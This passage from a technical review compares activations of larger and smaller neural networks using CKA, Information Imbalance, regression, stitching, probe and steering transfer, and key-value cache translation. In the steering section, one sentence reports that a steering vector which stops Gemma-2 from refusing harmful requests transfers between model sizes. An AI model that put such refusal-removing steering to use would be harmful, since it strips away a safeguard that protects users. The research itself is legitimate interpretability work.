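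CKA failed differently with 100,000 components, coming close to 1 even when the shorter vector contained only a small fraction of them. With unlimited samples, a vector that keeps a tenth of the components would have a CKA of √0.1, or about 0.32, with the full vector. With 2,500 samples, the expected value is about 0.9. When independent units far outnumber inputs, the activation vectors for any two inputs are almost perpendicular, so the matrix of dot products looks nearly the same for every network.

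This can affect comparisons of real models. Acevedo and colleagues concatenated the representations of the last 20 tokens of each sentence in DeepSeek-V3, giving vectors with 143,360 dimensions. CKA showed very high similarity between English and Italian in the earliest layers, where Information Imbalance and neighbourhood overlap showed little. Acevedo and colleagues suspect the high dimension is responsible.

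### What neighbours show and linear maps miss, and the reverse

Acevedo and colleagues give the parabola y = x² as a simple case of asymmetric information. The value of x determines y, but y does not determine the sign of x. Information Imbalance detects this asymmetry. If x is distributed symmetrically around zero, its correlation with y is 0, and linear regression explains none of the variance in either direction.

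Regression, in turn, detects differences that Information Imbalance misses. The earlier networks (X, 0) and (X, X² − 1) differ only in what a weighted sum can extract. R² is 1 when the larger network predicts the smaller and 1/3 when the smaller predicts the larger. Information Imbalance approaches 0 in both directions as the number of inputs grows, because inputs with nearly the same X are close in both networks. It therefore doesn't show what a linear probe could read from each network.

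Information Imbalance can also fail to detect that one representation is fully contained in another. Suppose the larger network has 1,000 independent features of equal variance, and the smaller network has just one of them. Large-to-small R² is 1, because a linear map can ignore the other 999 features. But an input's nearest neighbour in the larger network depends on all 1,000 features together, so the neighbour's value on the shared feature is almost arbitrary. For any realistic number of inputs, Δ is close to 1 in both directions.

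Information Imbalance also depends on variance. *Compressing local atomic neighbourhood descriptors* notes that the measure is insensitive to changes of scale because it uses ranks. That holds when all distances in a network grow or shrink together, but stretching one unit can change which inputs are neighbours. *Ranking the information content of distance measures* gives the example of a three-dimensional Gaussian with little variance along the third axis. Distances with and without that axis gave almost the same neighbours, so the two descriptions are practically equivalent under Information Imbalance, even though a linear map from the full description could recover the third coordinate exactly.

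The finding that, in later layers, DeepSeek-V3 predicts Llama3-8b better than the reverse is therefore about neighbourhoods and doesn't imply any particular value of R².

### Subspace containment

Another approach is to test whether the subspace spanned by one network's columns lies inside the other's, using the principal angles between the two subspaces. The cosines of these angles are the singular values of Q_LᵀQ_S, which are also the canonical correlations.

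Some scores built from these angles are symmetric. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) averages the cosines to compare the subspaces that carry different variables of an arithmetic task within a Llama model. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) divides the overlap of two subspaces by the dimension of the smaller one. In both cases, a score of 1 means that the subspaces are identical or that the smaller lies inside the larger, but it doesn't show which.

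Dividing instead by the dimension of one subspace makes the score directional. The containment of S in L is ‖Q_LᵀQ_S‖² / k_S, and the containment of L in S is ‖Q_LᵀQ_S‖² / k_L. These equal the regression scores after whitening.

The normalised inclusion score in *Native Hierarchical and Compositional Representations with Subspace Embeddings* (2025) also equals 1 if and only if the first subspace lies inside the second. The paper compares it to a conditional probability, the chance that something belongs to the second given that it belongs to the first. For the nested pair, the score is 1 from the smaller subspace to the larger and 2/3 in the other direction.

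A stricter alternative is the asymmetric angle in *Blade Products and the Angle Bivector of Subspaces* (2019). Its cosine is the factor by which volumes in one subspace shrink when projected onto the other. In the nested pair, the angle from the smaller subspace to the larger is 0°. The angle from the larger to the smaller is 90°, because projecting a three-dimensional volume onto a plane leaves zero volume. This measure sharply distinguishes containment from non-containment, but it is too strict for noisy activations because the cosine from the smaller subspace to the larger is the product of the cosines of all principal angles. With 1,000 angles whose cosines are each 0.99, the product is about 0.00004, so the angle is nearly 90° even though every direction matches closely.

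### Directional CKA and the problem of width

*The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses two further directional measures and argues that models of images and of three-dimensional shapes converge towards the representations of language models. The main measure, cycle-kNN, compares two networks, X and Y. For each input, it finds the k nearest neighbours in Y, then collects each neighbour's k nearest neighbours in X. The score from X to Y is the share of inputs that reappear in their own collection.

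The two directions always give the same score when k = 1, but can differ from k = 2 onward. In an example with six inputs, the scores are 5/6 and 1/2. A difference in spread can cause asymmetry even when neither network has more features than the other. Zhang and colleagues generated pairs of datasets with the same 128 dimensions and made one dataset in each pair up to five times more spread out than the other. This alone produced an asymmetry, which grew with the difference in spread.

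A supplementary check used directional CKA, an asymmetric variant of CKA. Between vision and language models, the score was 2.07 from vision to language and 0.63 from language to vision, which agreed with cycle-kNN. Between vision models and models of three-dimensional shapes, it was 17.4 from vision to shapes and 5.6 from shapes to vision, the opposite of what cycle-kNN found. Directional CKA can exceed 1, so it can't be read as a share of explained variance the way R² can.

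Zhang and colleagues warn that unequal widths create part of this asymmetry. The vision models they used typically have at least 768 dimensions, and the language models' widths vary between families. Some of the gap between 2.07 and 0.63 may therefore reflect the number of dimensions rather than what the models learned. Zhang and colleagues do not treat the result as independent confirmation.

The table gives each measure's score for the nested pair. Where a measure has two scores, the large-to-small score comes first. Lower scores are better for Information Imbalance, and its values are the limits for Gaussian features and many inputs.

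| Measure | Direction | Nested pair | Unchanged by | Effect of width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Hidden | 0.82 | Rotation, overall scaling | Approaches 1 when independent units far outnumber inputs |
| Mean squared canonical correlation | Hidden | 1 | Any invertible linear map | Ignores the larger network's extra directions |
| Angular Procrustes | Hidden | 35° | Rotation, overall scaling | Needs equal widths; reduction by PCA can remove the difference |
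| RSA (Euclidean distances) | Hidden | Below 1 | Rotation, order-preserving changes to distances | Accepts any widths |
| Neighbourhood overlap | Hidden | Below 1 | Rotation, order-preserving changes to distances | Accepts any widths |
| Regression R² | Shown | 1 and 0.67 | Any invertible linear map of the source; rotation and overall scaling of the target | A source with few directions has a ceiling below 1 |
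| Information Imbalance | Shown | 0 and 0.33 | Rotation, order-preserving changes to distances | The gap shrinks in very high dimensions |
| Subspace containment | Shown | 1 and 0.67 | Any invertible linear map | The ratio of the scores equals the ratio of dimensions |
| Directional CKA | Shown | Depends on the normalisation | Depends on the normalisation | Unequal widths create part of the gap |

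## How well do larger models' activations predict smaller models', and the reverse?

Few studies have tested the linear claim directly by fitting regressions in both directions between a large and a small network. The closest comparison of a very large language model with a much smaller one uses Information Imbalance, a measure based on nearest neighbours. By that measure, the larger model is the better predictor only in the later layers. The available regression scores for language models of clearly different sizes cover only one direction per pair. Researchers have fitted regressions in both directions between models of similar size, and between autoencoders of different sizes.

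### DeepSeek-V3 and Llama3-8b

Acevedo and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3 and the much smaller Llama3-8b the same English sentences, which came from novels and were 40 to 80 tokens long. They dropped the last two tokens of each sentence, which were punctuation, and represented the sentence by the average of the 20 token vectors before them. They then computed Information Imbalance in both directions between layers at equal relative depth, and estimated the error by repeating the calculation on five random halves of the sentences.

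The values were very small in both directions in the very first layers, which suggests that the two models start from similar word embeddings. The values rose to a small peak at about 10% of the depth. From there to roughly the halfway point, each model predicted the other best, and neither direction had an advantage. The gap in favour of DeepSeek-V3, which Acevedo and colleagues call "massive", appeared only in the second half. They suggest that the middle layers hold the most universal semantic information, which both models would represent similarly.

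This result comes from one pair of models, and the gap can't be attributed to size alone. Different companies trained the models, and DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

A similar gap appears within a single network. When DeepSeek-V3 processed English sentences and their Italian translations, the English activations predicted the Italian ones better than the reverse, most clearly in the last quarter of the network. Around the middle, each set predicted the other equally well. Four other languages gave the same overall pattern. Many kinds of difference, whether between models or texts, may therefore show up as an asymmetry in late layers.

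### How the choice of layer can reverse the result

Even within one model and one language, layers differ in how well they predict each other. Acevedo and colleagues compared the first, central and last layers of each model with all its other layers. Central layers predicted the others well, and the others predicted them about equally well. Late layers predicted early ones much better than the reverse. De la Jara and colleagues found the same order in vision models, with a different measure.

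Acevedo and colleagues conjecture that the last layer predicts well because it keeps the semantic information that the central layers extracted and also contains, like the early layers, the information about specific tokens needed to predict the next word.

When the layers come from two different models, how well one predicts the other depends on both this depth effect and the difference between the models. The researchers compared one fixed layer of one model with every layer of the other, again giving both models the same English sentences.

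| Fixed layer | Compared with | Better predictor |
|---|---|---|
| First layer of DeepSeek-V3 | Second half of Llama3-8b | Llama3-8b |
| First layer of Llama3-8b | Second half of DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
| Central layer of DeepSeek-V3 | Second half of Llama3-8b | Neither clearly |
| Central layer of Llama3-8b | Second half of DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
| Last layer of DeepSeek-V3 | All layers of Llama3-8b | DeepSeek-V3 |
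| Last layer of Llama3-8b | First half of DeepSeek-V3 | Llama3-8b |
| Last layer of Llama3-8b | Second half of DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3 |

In two of these comparisons, the smaller model is the better predictor because one of its late layers is compared with an early layer of the larger model. Acevedo and colleagues suggest that in the third row, the stronger model's advantage and the later layer's advantage roughly cancel out.

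Comparing layers at equal relative depth doesn't fully remove this problem. In the translation experiments, the layer at which English best predicted Italian came slightly earlier in larger models. A larger model may therefore be at a slightly later stage of processing than a smaller one at the same relative depth, which would make it look like a better predictor.

The last row of the table shows that depth cannot fully explain the asymmetry. The layers in the second half of DeepSeek-V3 predicted Llama3-8b's last layer better than it predicted them, even though Llama3-8b has no later layer. DeepSeek-V3's last layer also had a clear advantage over Llama3-8b's last layer, where the two models are equal in relative depth.

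Acevedo and colleagues have not yet repeated these comparisons with linear maps or with model stitching (joining the first part of one network to the last part of another).

### A language model and smaller vision models

The same researchers also compared DeepSeek-V3 with vision networks. They gave the vision networks photographs and gave DeepSeek-V3 five human-written captions per photograph, joined together. They always took DeepSeek-V3's activations from about 60% of its depth, and searched the vision network for the layer with the lowest Information Imbalance in each direction.

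With DinoV2-large, the lowest values were about 0.10 from the language model to the vision model and 0.30 in the reverse direction. With the larger image-gpt-large, they were about 0.40 and 0.60. The asymmetry again favoured the language model when Llama3.1-8B replaced DeepSeek-V3.

The larger network was the better predictor in each case, but it processed text while the smaller one processed images. Five captions and a photograph don't contain the same information, so the asymmetry could come from the inputs. A smaller target also isn't necessarily easier to predict. DeepSeek-V3 predicted the small version of DinoV2 slightly worse (0.15) than the base and large versions (0.10 for both).

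Training two networks together can also make prediction between them more symmetric. CLIP pairs an image encoder of about 303 million parameters with a text encoder of about 123 million, trained together to match images with captions. The Information Imbalance between them differed less by direction than it did between DeepSeek-V3 and the vision networks.

### From Pythia 1.4B to Pythia 410M

Yenugula's comparison of Pythia 1.4B and Pythia 410M is the most controlled case of linear regression from a larger language model to a smaller one. Both models were trained on the Pile, a collection of texts, and have 24 layers and 16 attention heads. They differ only in width, so each layer can be paired with the layer at the same depth in the other model. The regression used one pooled vector for each 128-token sequence from the Pile.

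The held-out R² averaged 0.844 over these pairs of layers. Yenugula also fitted a Procrustes rotation with a single overall rescaling, which gave an R² of 0.717. Rotation and uniform rescaling therefore account for most of what the larger model linearly predicts in the smaller one, and stretching or shrinking directions by different amounts adds about 0.13. Both scores dipped at layers 3 to 5.

Comparison with an untrained network helps show how much of the similarity comes from training. Linear CKA between corresponding layers of the two trained models averaged 0.898. When Yenugula replaced the smaller model with a randomly initialised copy, the average fell to 0.059. Correcting for CKA's bias in limited samples changed neither value by more than 0.002.

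This control applies only to CKA. A regression from the trained 1.4B model to the untrained 410M model could score much higher than 0.059, because regression can rescale the source's directions to fit the target. We therefore can't infer from the CKA result how much of the 0.844 depends on training.

CKA also failed to identify corresponding layers in this pair. Only 3 of the larger model's 24 layers had their closest match at the same position in the smaller model, because roughly layers 4 to 22 all looked nearly identical. Yenugula therefore relies on the regression as the main evidence of similarity.

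The models' embedding matrices, which contain one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary, matched much less well. On tokens left out of the fit, a linear map from the larger model to the smaller one reached an R² of only 0.248 for the input embeddings and 0.386 for the output embeddings. Each row of the input embedding is also the vector the model starts from when it processes that token. The low score may partly reflect rare tokens, because this regression counts every token in the vocabulary equally, while ordinary text consists mostly of common ones.

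Without a small-to-large regression, these scores don't directly measure asymmetry. But the Procrustes score limits how low the small-to-large score could be, because a rotation can be reversed. The rotation aligns 1,024 perpendicular directions in the larger model's activations with the smaller model's 1,024 units. If these directions carry a share q of the larger model's variance, then reversing the rotation and adjusting the scale predicts the larger model's activations from the smaller model's with an R² of at least q times the Procrustes score on the same inputs. A linear regression is less constrained, so with enough data it does at least as well.

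If q were 0.9, for example, a Procrustes score of 0.717 would imply a small-to-large R² of at least 0.65. The asymmetry in this pair can therefore be very large only if much of the 1.4B model's variance lies outside the directions that match the 410M model.

### From Qwen3-1.7B to larger Qwen3 models

*VERS* (2026) reports small-to-large scores for a different family of models, Qwen3. It develops a method on Qwen3-1.7B that shortens a language model's reasoning by changing its activations, then uses linear maps to transfer the method to larger Qwen3 models, including the 8B model and 30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters.

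Each row of the regression was a single token position, which is possible because the Qwen3 models share a tokenizer. For each pair of models, the fit used about 47,000 positions from web documents and reasoning traces, plus 24,000 from web and chat text. The layers used were all about 70% of the way through their models. The study fitted separate ridge maps for each direction, but all its cross-model scores measure how well a map reproduces the larger model's activations.

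The scores below are fractions of variance explained on 10,000 new positions from web and chat text. The study scaled every prediction and target to unit length before scoring, so the scores are not exactly comparable with ordinary R².

| How the larger model's activations are predicted | 8B | 30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map from the 1.7B model | 0.437 | 0.500 |
| Linear map plus a small neural network, from the 1.7B model | 0.465 | 0.512 |
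| Round trip: larger model to 1.7B and back | 0.584 | 0.686 |

The linear map from the 1.7B model leaves half or more of the variance in the larger models' activations unexplained. Adding a neural network with 4,096 hidden units improves the score by less than 0.03, so moderate nonlinearity recovers little of the missing variance. *VERS* describes these as the best maps tried, not as upper limits.

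The small-to-large score is higher for the larger of the two targets, at 0.500 for 30B-A3B compared with 0.437 for the 8B model. If larger models simply contained more and more that a small model can't predict, the score should fall as the target grows. Two targets with different architectures aren't enough to establish a trend, but they show that a target with more parameters can be easier to predict.

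The round trip does not reveal the missing large-to-small score, even though it starts with the large-to-small map. It sends the larger model's activations into the 1.7B model's space and back, and it can score higher than the direct small-to-large map even when there is no asymmetry. Suppose each network had a single unit, and the squared correlation between the two units were 0.5. Each unit would then predict the other with an R² of 0.5. The round trip would return half the original value, leaving an error with a quarter of the original variance, so its score would be 0.75.

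With unpenalised regression and unlimited data, the round trip never scores lower than the direct small-to-large map, because it starts from the activations it must reproduce. The scores of 0.584 and 0.686 are therefore compatible with a large asymmetry, a small one or none.

The scores of 0.844, from Pythia 1.4B to 410M, and 0.437, from Qwen3-1.7B to 8B, come from different models, size ratios, layers, texts and scoring methods. One also comes from vectors that summarise whole sequences, and the other from individual tokens. The gap between them therefore doesn't show that large-to-small prediction is much easier.

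*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) also maps a small model's activations to those of a larger one at a similar relative depth. The goal is to use small models to steer large ones, which requires only the small-to-large map.

### Two-way regressions between models of similar size

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) used ridge regression to predict each model's activations from each of the others', for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They fitted the six regressions on neutral text, using activations at the last token of each text from a layer at about 44% of each model's depth.

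On held-out neutral text, R² ranged from 0.48 to 0.70, so the two directions differ by at most 0.22 for any pair. The largest model has only 1.5 times as many parameters as the smallest, which is too narrow a range to test the effect of scale. The chosen layer is also in the first half of each network, where Acevedo and colleagues found no asymmetry between DeepSeek-V3 and Llama3-8b.

The same maps did worse on the Yelp reviews and answers to trivia-style questions that Sadeghi and Becker used to study sentiment and truthfulness. R² ranged from 0.13 to 0.47, and even the highest value was below the lowest on neutral text. How well one model linearly predicts another therefore depends partly on the texts, and a map that works well on general text can miss much of the variation that matters for a particular question.

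Networks of the same size can also predict each other unequally when their layers differ in rank, as in the linear networks of Braun and colleagues. The higher-rank layers in those networks also responded to parts of the input that the task did not require. The average score differed only slightly between pairs of networks that computed the same function and pairs that did not.

### Autoencoders of different capacity

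Researchers have run regressions in both directions between sparse autoencoders of clearly different sizes. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite a vector of activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active for any one input. In *Beyond Top Words*, Joh and Yu (2026) trained such autoencoders to find topics in collections of documents. An embedding model turned each document into a vector of 4,096 numbers, which each autoencoder then rewrote.

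The smallest autoencoder in the comparison had 8,192 features, of which at most 4 could be active for a document. The largest had 20,480, of which at most 32 could be active. Joh and Yu kept only the features they could interpret. One language model wrote a short description of each feature, and another used the description to guess which documents the feature was active in. A feature passed if these guesses were accurate enough. For a collection of newsgroup posts, this left 372 features in the smallest autoencoder and 1,923 in the largest.

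They then fitted ridge regressions in both directions between pairs from four autoencoders, using ten random splits of the documents. Most features are inactive in most documents, so they weighted errors on active features ten times as heavily as errors on inactive ones. They divided this weighted error by the error of a map that always predicts zero. The table shows the large-to-small error minus the small-to-large error, so a negative value means the larger autoencoder was the better predictor.

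| Documents | Median difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups (online posts) | −0.111 | −0.223 to 0.052 |
| Web of Science (abstracts) | −0.099 | −0.164 to −0.048 |
| Reuters (news stories) | −0.102 | −0.139 to −0.057 |

For the scientific abstracts and the news stories, larger autoencoders predicted smaller ones better in almost every pair. For the newsgroup posts, the median difference was about the same, but its interval included zero, and the asymmetry was strongest between the smallest and largest autoencoders. These differences can't be converted directly into differences in R², which gives all entries equal weight and uses the mean as its baseline.

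Joh and Yu interpret the result as a difference in detail. In their reading, the larger autoencoders' features contain enough information to reconstruct those of the smaller ones, while the reverse is harder. They caution that this doesn't show that each feature of a small autoencoder splits neatly into several features of a large one, and that the regressions may miss nonlinear relationships.

This is the clearest case of the expected asymmetry in linear regressions, but it compares autoencoders of different sizes rather than a strong and a weak language model. All the autoencoders in each comparison took the same document vectors as input, so the larger ones had no additional knowledge. They had more features for describing the same information, and more of these could be active at once. On the newsgroup posts, the largest autoencoder had about five times as many interpretable features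 as the smallest, so it also had many more columns to predict from as a source and many more to be predicted as a target.

### Wide and narrow networks

An early comparison, *Wider Networks Learn Better Features* (2019), used visual inspection instead of regression. It trained two networks to recognise handwritten digits, one with 20 hidden units and the other with 2,048, and both reached 99.0% accuracy. A two-dimensional map of the wide network's activations showed groups within individual digits that the narrow network's map lacked. One group consisted of 4s whose upper strokes close to form a triangle.

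This fits the idea that the wider network represents additional distinctions, which would make it harder to predict from the narrow one. But the wide network did not just add more units to the same ones found in the narrow network. The narrow network's units tended to respond to images that looked like whole digits, and the study found no subset of the wide network's units that did the same. A linear map might still recover the narrow network's units as weighted sums of many units in the wide one, but the study did not test this.

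*Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks* (2021) used linear regression within one network, predicting the whole last hidden layer of a wide image classifier from groups of that layer's neurons. For very small groups, R² rose almost in proportion to the number of neurons, up to about 6 neurons for a version of the handwritten digits, 20 for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in 10 categories) and 60 for CIFAR-100 (100 categories). Large enough groups reconstructed the whole layer almost perfectly, even with far fewer neurons than the layer.

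In the other direction, the whole layer predicts any group of its own neurons perfectly, because those neurons are part of the source. Both scores are then close to 1, and the asymmetry almost disappears despite the large difference in width. The extra neurons mostly repeat, with some noise, what the group already represents. This redundancy developed only in networks that were wide enough and trained to perform as well as possible. The groups also came from the same training run as the layer they predicted, an advantage that a separately trained narrow network would not have.

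## Do maps fitted in each direction preserve what the models do?

Researchers test whether a map preserves what a network uses by putting mapped activations into a working model and measuring its output. In these tests, large-to-small and small-to-large maps both often preserve much of the model's performance, and neither direction is consistently better. A map's R² does not show whether it will preserve performance, since some maps with a high R² fail and some with a low R² work.

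A map's R² may not predict how well it preserves performance, because R² weights errors by their size, while their effect on the output depends on how later layers use the activations. Suppose a map produces L̂ instead of the larger network's activations L, and the next layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. The error then becomes (L − L̂)W. If the residual L − L̂ lies in the null space of W, it has no effect, but if W amplifies the residual, even a small one can greatly reduce performance. For example, in the nested pair (a, b, c) and (a, b), the small-to-large map loses only c. A layer that uses only a and b would work as before, while a layer that uses only c would receive no useful input.

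### Stitching in both directions

In model stitching, the first layers of one model process the input, an affine map converts their activations into a second model's coordinates, and the second model's last layers compute the output. For language models, the usual score is next-token loss, which is lower when the stitched model assigns higher probability to the correct next token. If this loss is close to the second model's own, the second model's last layers can use the mapped activations.

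Chen and colleagues stitched pairs of models from the same family in both directions. They fitted the maps to reproduce activations rather than to lower the loss, so the maps could not succeed by learning to predict text themselves.

| Smaller and larger model | Own losses | Small-to-large | Large-to-small | Small to large and back | Large to small and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 and 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.62 | 3.29 |
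| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 and 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 3.07 | 2.81 |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 and 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.53 | 2.66 |

Which direction looks better depends on the baseline. Relative to the receiving model's own loss, small-to-large stitching increases loss more in all three pairs, by 27%, 11% and 39%, compared with 17%, 9% and 8% for large-to-small. But the small-to-large increases also reflect the smaller model's weaker first layers. In absolute terms, small-to-large stitching gives the lower loss for Pythia and GPT-2 and the higher loss for Gemma. The GPT-2 small-to-large model has a loss of 3.08, almost exactly the same as GPT-2 small alone. Chen and colleagues conclude that the weaker model of each pair limits how well the stitched model performs.

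The round trips test whether the smaller model's width is the problem. Gemma-2 9B has 3,584 dimensions and the 2B model has 2,304, yet sending the 9B model's activations down and back up raises its loss by only 13%, compared with 39% for direct small-to-large stitching. The smaller width therefore can't explain most of the loss increase from stitching. The round trips are weaker evidence about whether the models share features, because Chen and colleagues trained each pair of maps to undo each other. Such maps can store information in the smaller model's space in a form that the smaller model never uses.

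Stitching can also be asymmetric between models of the same size. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) compared small transformers with different activation functions, the nonlinear step inside each layer. Some used the common GeLU function and others used SoLU, which shrinks small values and amplifies large ones. Feeding GeLU activations into a SoLU model raised the loss less than the reverse at every layer tested. Brown and colleagues conjecture that SoLU reduces a layer's capacity.

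As a control, they also stitched each model to itself, where a perfect map would leave the activations unchanged. Both cross-model stitches did worse than these controls, so difficulty in fitting the map can't explain the whole penalty. However, the SoLU model was easier to stitch to itself than the GeLU model was. Part of the asymmetry may therefore arise because it is easier to map activations into SoLU models, not because GeLU activations contain more information.

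### Moving features and probes

A pair of maps can also transfer a sparse autoencoder from a smaller model to a larger one. Chen and colleagues map the larger model's activations into the smaller model's space, apply the smaller model's autoencoder, and map the result back. Since both maps are affine, these steps amount to a new autoencoder that works directly on the larger model's activations.

The transferred autoencoders reconstruct activations much less accurately. The share of variance left unexplained rises from 0.21 in Gemma-2 2B to 0.42 in the 9B model, and from 0.11 in the smaller GPT-2 model to 0.39 in the larger. Chen and colleagues attribute part of this to rank: the transferred autoencoder can detect and write only as many independent directions as the smaller model has. The test uses both maps, so it doesn't show which one is responsible for the rest.

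The maps still transfer features that are a useful starting point. Training an autoencoder for Pythia 160M from these features took 30–50% less computation to reach about 90% explained variance than training from random weights.

Probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a concept from activations, give a cleaner test of the large-to-small direction. Chen and colleagues trained probes on Pythia 70M and applied them, without retraining, to activations mapped down from Pythia 160M. Averaged over eight classification datasets, the transferred probes were about as accurate as probes trained directly on the larger model. The map therefore preserves most of the information these probes use, in the form the smaller model represents it.

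Results were more mixed for probes that read only a few autoencoder features. Without retraining, these probes did poorly on the code and language datasets. Retraining them on the same features restored their accuracy, which shows that the features still carried the information and only the old probes no longer fit.

Chen and colleagues wanted to find out which features transfer badly, so they asked a language model to rewrite sentences with the same structure but a different meaning. They classed a feature as structural if it responded to every version of a sentence, and as semantic otherwise. A feature for the last comma in a list, for example, would be structural. They then compared each feature's estimated contribution to next-token predictions in the smaller model with that of its transferred copy in the larger one.

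In GPT-2, structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either well or badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use most of their extra dimensions for increasingly specific meanings. The comparison is correlational, and they describe their classification as noisy. In a separate test, a feature that reduces attention in GPT-2 small also did so for one part of GPT-2 medium, but it had the opposite effect there too, which they could not explain.

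### Steering

A steering vector is a direction in a model's activations that researchers strengthen or weaken to change its behaviour. Chen and colleagues found vectors that make Gemma-2 models answer in a particular language, then transferred them between the 2B and 9B models in both directions. They used 163 prompts, none of which included an instruction to answer in the target language. The table gives the percentage of answers in that language, and its averages cover all 20 languages.

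| Language | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81 | 79 | 85 | 83 |
| French | 83 | 77 | 9 | 69 |
| Greek | 85 | 48 | 87 | 4 |
| Hungarian | 72 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Average of 20 | 54 | 29 | 32 | 22 |

Unsteered models almost never answered in these languages, so the prompts can't account for the successes. The German vector works almost perfectly in both directions, while the Greek one mostly fails when mapped from the small model to the large one. In French, the 9B model responds far better to the 2B model's vector than to its own. A model's own vector therefore doesn't set an upper limit on how well a mapped vector can steer it, and the averages reflect more than the quality of the maps.

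Transfer worked better for languages that were more common in OpenWebText, the dataset used to fit the maps. Regression would produce this pattern, since rare languages contribute little to the variance a map has to reproduce. Vectors for following formatting instructions also transferred poorly, especially from small to large models. Chen and colleagues suspect these vectors depend on the special tokens that mark turns in a chat, which OpenWebText lacks.

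*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* proposes a reason steering vectors should transfer. It assumes that models with the same tokenizer and training data share a universal set of features, and that each model projects these features linearly into its own lower-dimensional space. Let U be the universal representation, with one row per input. Ignoring constants, the small and large models' activations are S = UP_S and L = UP_L for some matrices P_S and P_L. The small-to-large map applies P_S⁺, the pseudoinverse of P_S, to take S back to the universal space, then applies P_L.

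The pseudoinverse can't restore directions that P_S has removed. The map's error is

L − SP_S⁺P_L = U(I − P_SP_S⁺)P_L,

which is zero only if the smaller model keeps every varying direction that the larger one uses. A shared feature space therefore doesn't guarantee accurate prediction in both directions. If the larger model keeps more of the shared space, the same assumptions predict the asymmetry. The hypothesis itself requires only an approximate map.

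The paper's direct evidence for a shared space is weak. It uses autoencoders with 16,384 features each from Gemma-2 2B and 9B, and linearly predicts the smaller model's feature vectors from the larger model's. The total remaining error is about 114, far below the error for random matrices. But the autoencoders were separate, so features with the same number need not correspond. If each feature vector has length 1, a common convention, regression with 3,584 predictors would leave an error of about 113 even if the features were paired arbitrarily. The comparison with random matrices is informative only if those matrices had the same overall size as the real ones.

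The steering tests are more persuasive. In both directions of transfer, a vector that stops Gemma-2 from refusing harmful requests had about the same effect as one found in the receiving model. This shows that the behaviour has a usable counterpart in the other model. However, the baseline was the unsteered model, so unrelated vectors might also weaken refusal.

A broader test used multiple-choice questions about a model's behaviour to compare the 9B model's answers under its own steering vectors with its answers under vectors transferred from the 2B model. The two sets of answers were highly correlated on most tasks. But because both sets come from the same model answering the same questions, they would correlate at low steering strengths even if the transferred vectors did nothing.

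The paper leaves open whether a very small model could steer a very large one, and notes that concurrent work by Oozeer and colleagues found mixed or negative results for affine maps. The direction that *VERS* uses to shorten reasoning also worked in the larger Qwen3 models, with the steering strength tuned separately for each. Steering only requires the map to carry one direction well. *VERS* also took a tool trained to explain the 1.7B model's activations in words and used it to read the larger models, but this transfer worked only partly.

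### Translating key-value caches

Some tests replace much more of a model's internal state. When a transformer reads a prompt, each attention layer computes a key vector and a value vector for every token and stores them in the key-value cache. To process a later token, the layer compares that token's query vector with the stored keys to set attention weights, then uses these weights to average the values. If a map can translate one model's cache into another's, the second model can continue from the prompt without processing it.

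Heo, Shafipour and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families*, fitted ridge regressions between the key-value caches of models in the same family, predicting each layer of the receiving model from several layers of the source. When mapping from Qwen3 14B to Qwen3 32B, the best single source layer explained an average of 56% of the variance in the keys and 32% in the values, measured on the text used for fitting. Eight layers explained 79% and 65%. A comparison between single layers can therefore underestimate how well one whole model's cache predicts another's.

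The next table shows small-to-large transfer. The average, taken over five benchmarks, is the share of the receiving model's above-chance accuracy that remains. The last two columns give the share of the receiving model's total accuracy that remains on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a passage.

| Source and receiver | Average, linear map | HellaSwag, linear map | HellaSwag, nonlinear map |
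|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B to 32B | 96% | 98% | 97% |
| Qwen3 8B to 32B | 81% | 95% | Not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B to 70B | 63% | 94% | Not tested |
| Ministral 3B to 8B | 66% | 93% | 92% |
| Ministral 3B to 14B | 15% | 68% | 92% |
| Ministral 8B to 14B | 11% | 59% | 96% |

High retention doesn't always make the transfer useful. In the four pairs where the linear map worked best, the larger model with the translated cache did slightly better than the smaller model alone on HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge (science questions), but worse on MMLU (broad knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics). Llama 3.1 8B alone solves 56% of the GSM8K problems and the 70B model alone solves 81%, but the 70B model solves only 15% when it uses the 8B model's translated cache.

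Heo and colleagues evaluated large-to-small transfer on fewer tasks. Between Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, HellaSwag retention was 94% from small to large but only 37% from large to small. That 37% corresponds to an accuracy of about 29%, where guessing gives 25%. Between Ministral 3B and 8B, retention was 93% in both directions. When conversations switched between Qwen3 14B and 32B, performance stayed close to the receiving model's own in both directions over ten turns. Even where large-to-small maps predict representations better, they may not preserve performance better.

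Across 12 transfers, six in each direction, R² for the keys on the fitting text had a correlation of −0.20 with HellaSwag retention. Retention correlated more strongly, at 0.57, with how closely the attention layers' output matched their output with the receiver's own cache, although this figure is uncertain because there were only 12 transfers.

Both transfers to Ministral 14B failed because the linear maps did not generalise. On HellaSwag text, their R² for the keys was −7.8 from the 3B model and −3.2 from the 8B model, much worse than predicting the mean. Replacing each linear map with a small neural network raised HellaSwag retention to 92% and 96%, even though R² for the keys remained slightly below zero. The networks had moved the errors away from directions that the queries use. The networks used the same source caches as the linear maps, so a lack of information in the smaller models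 can't explain the linear maps' failure on HellaSwag.

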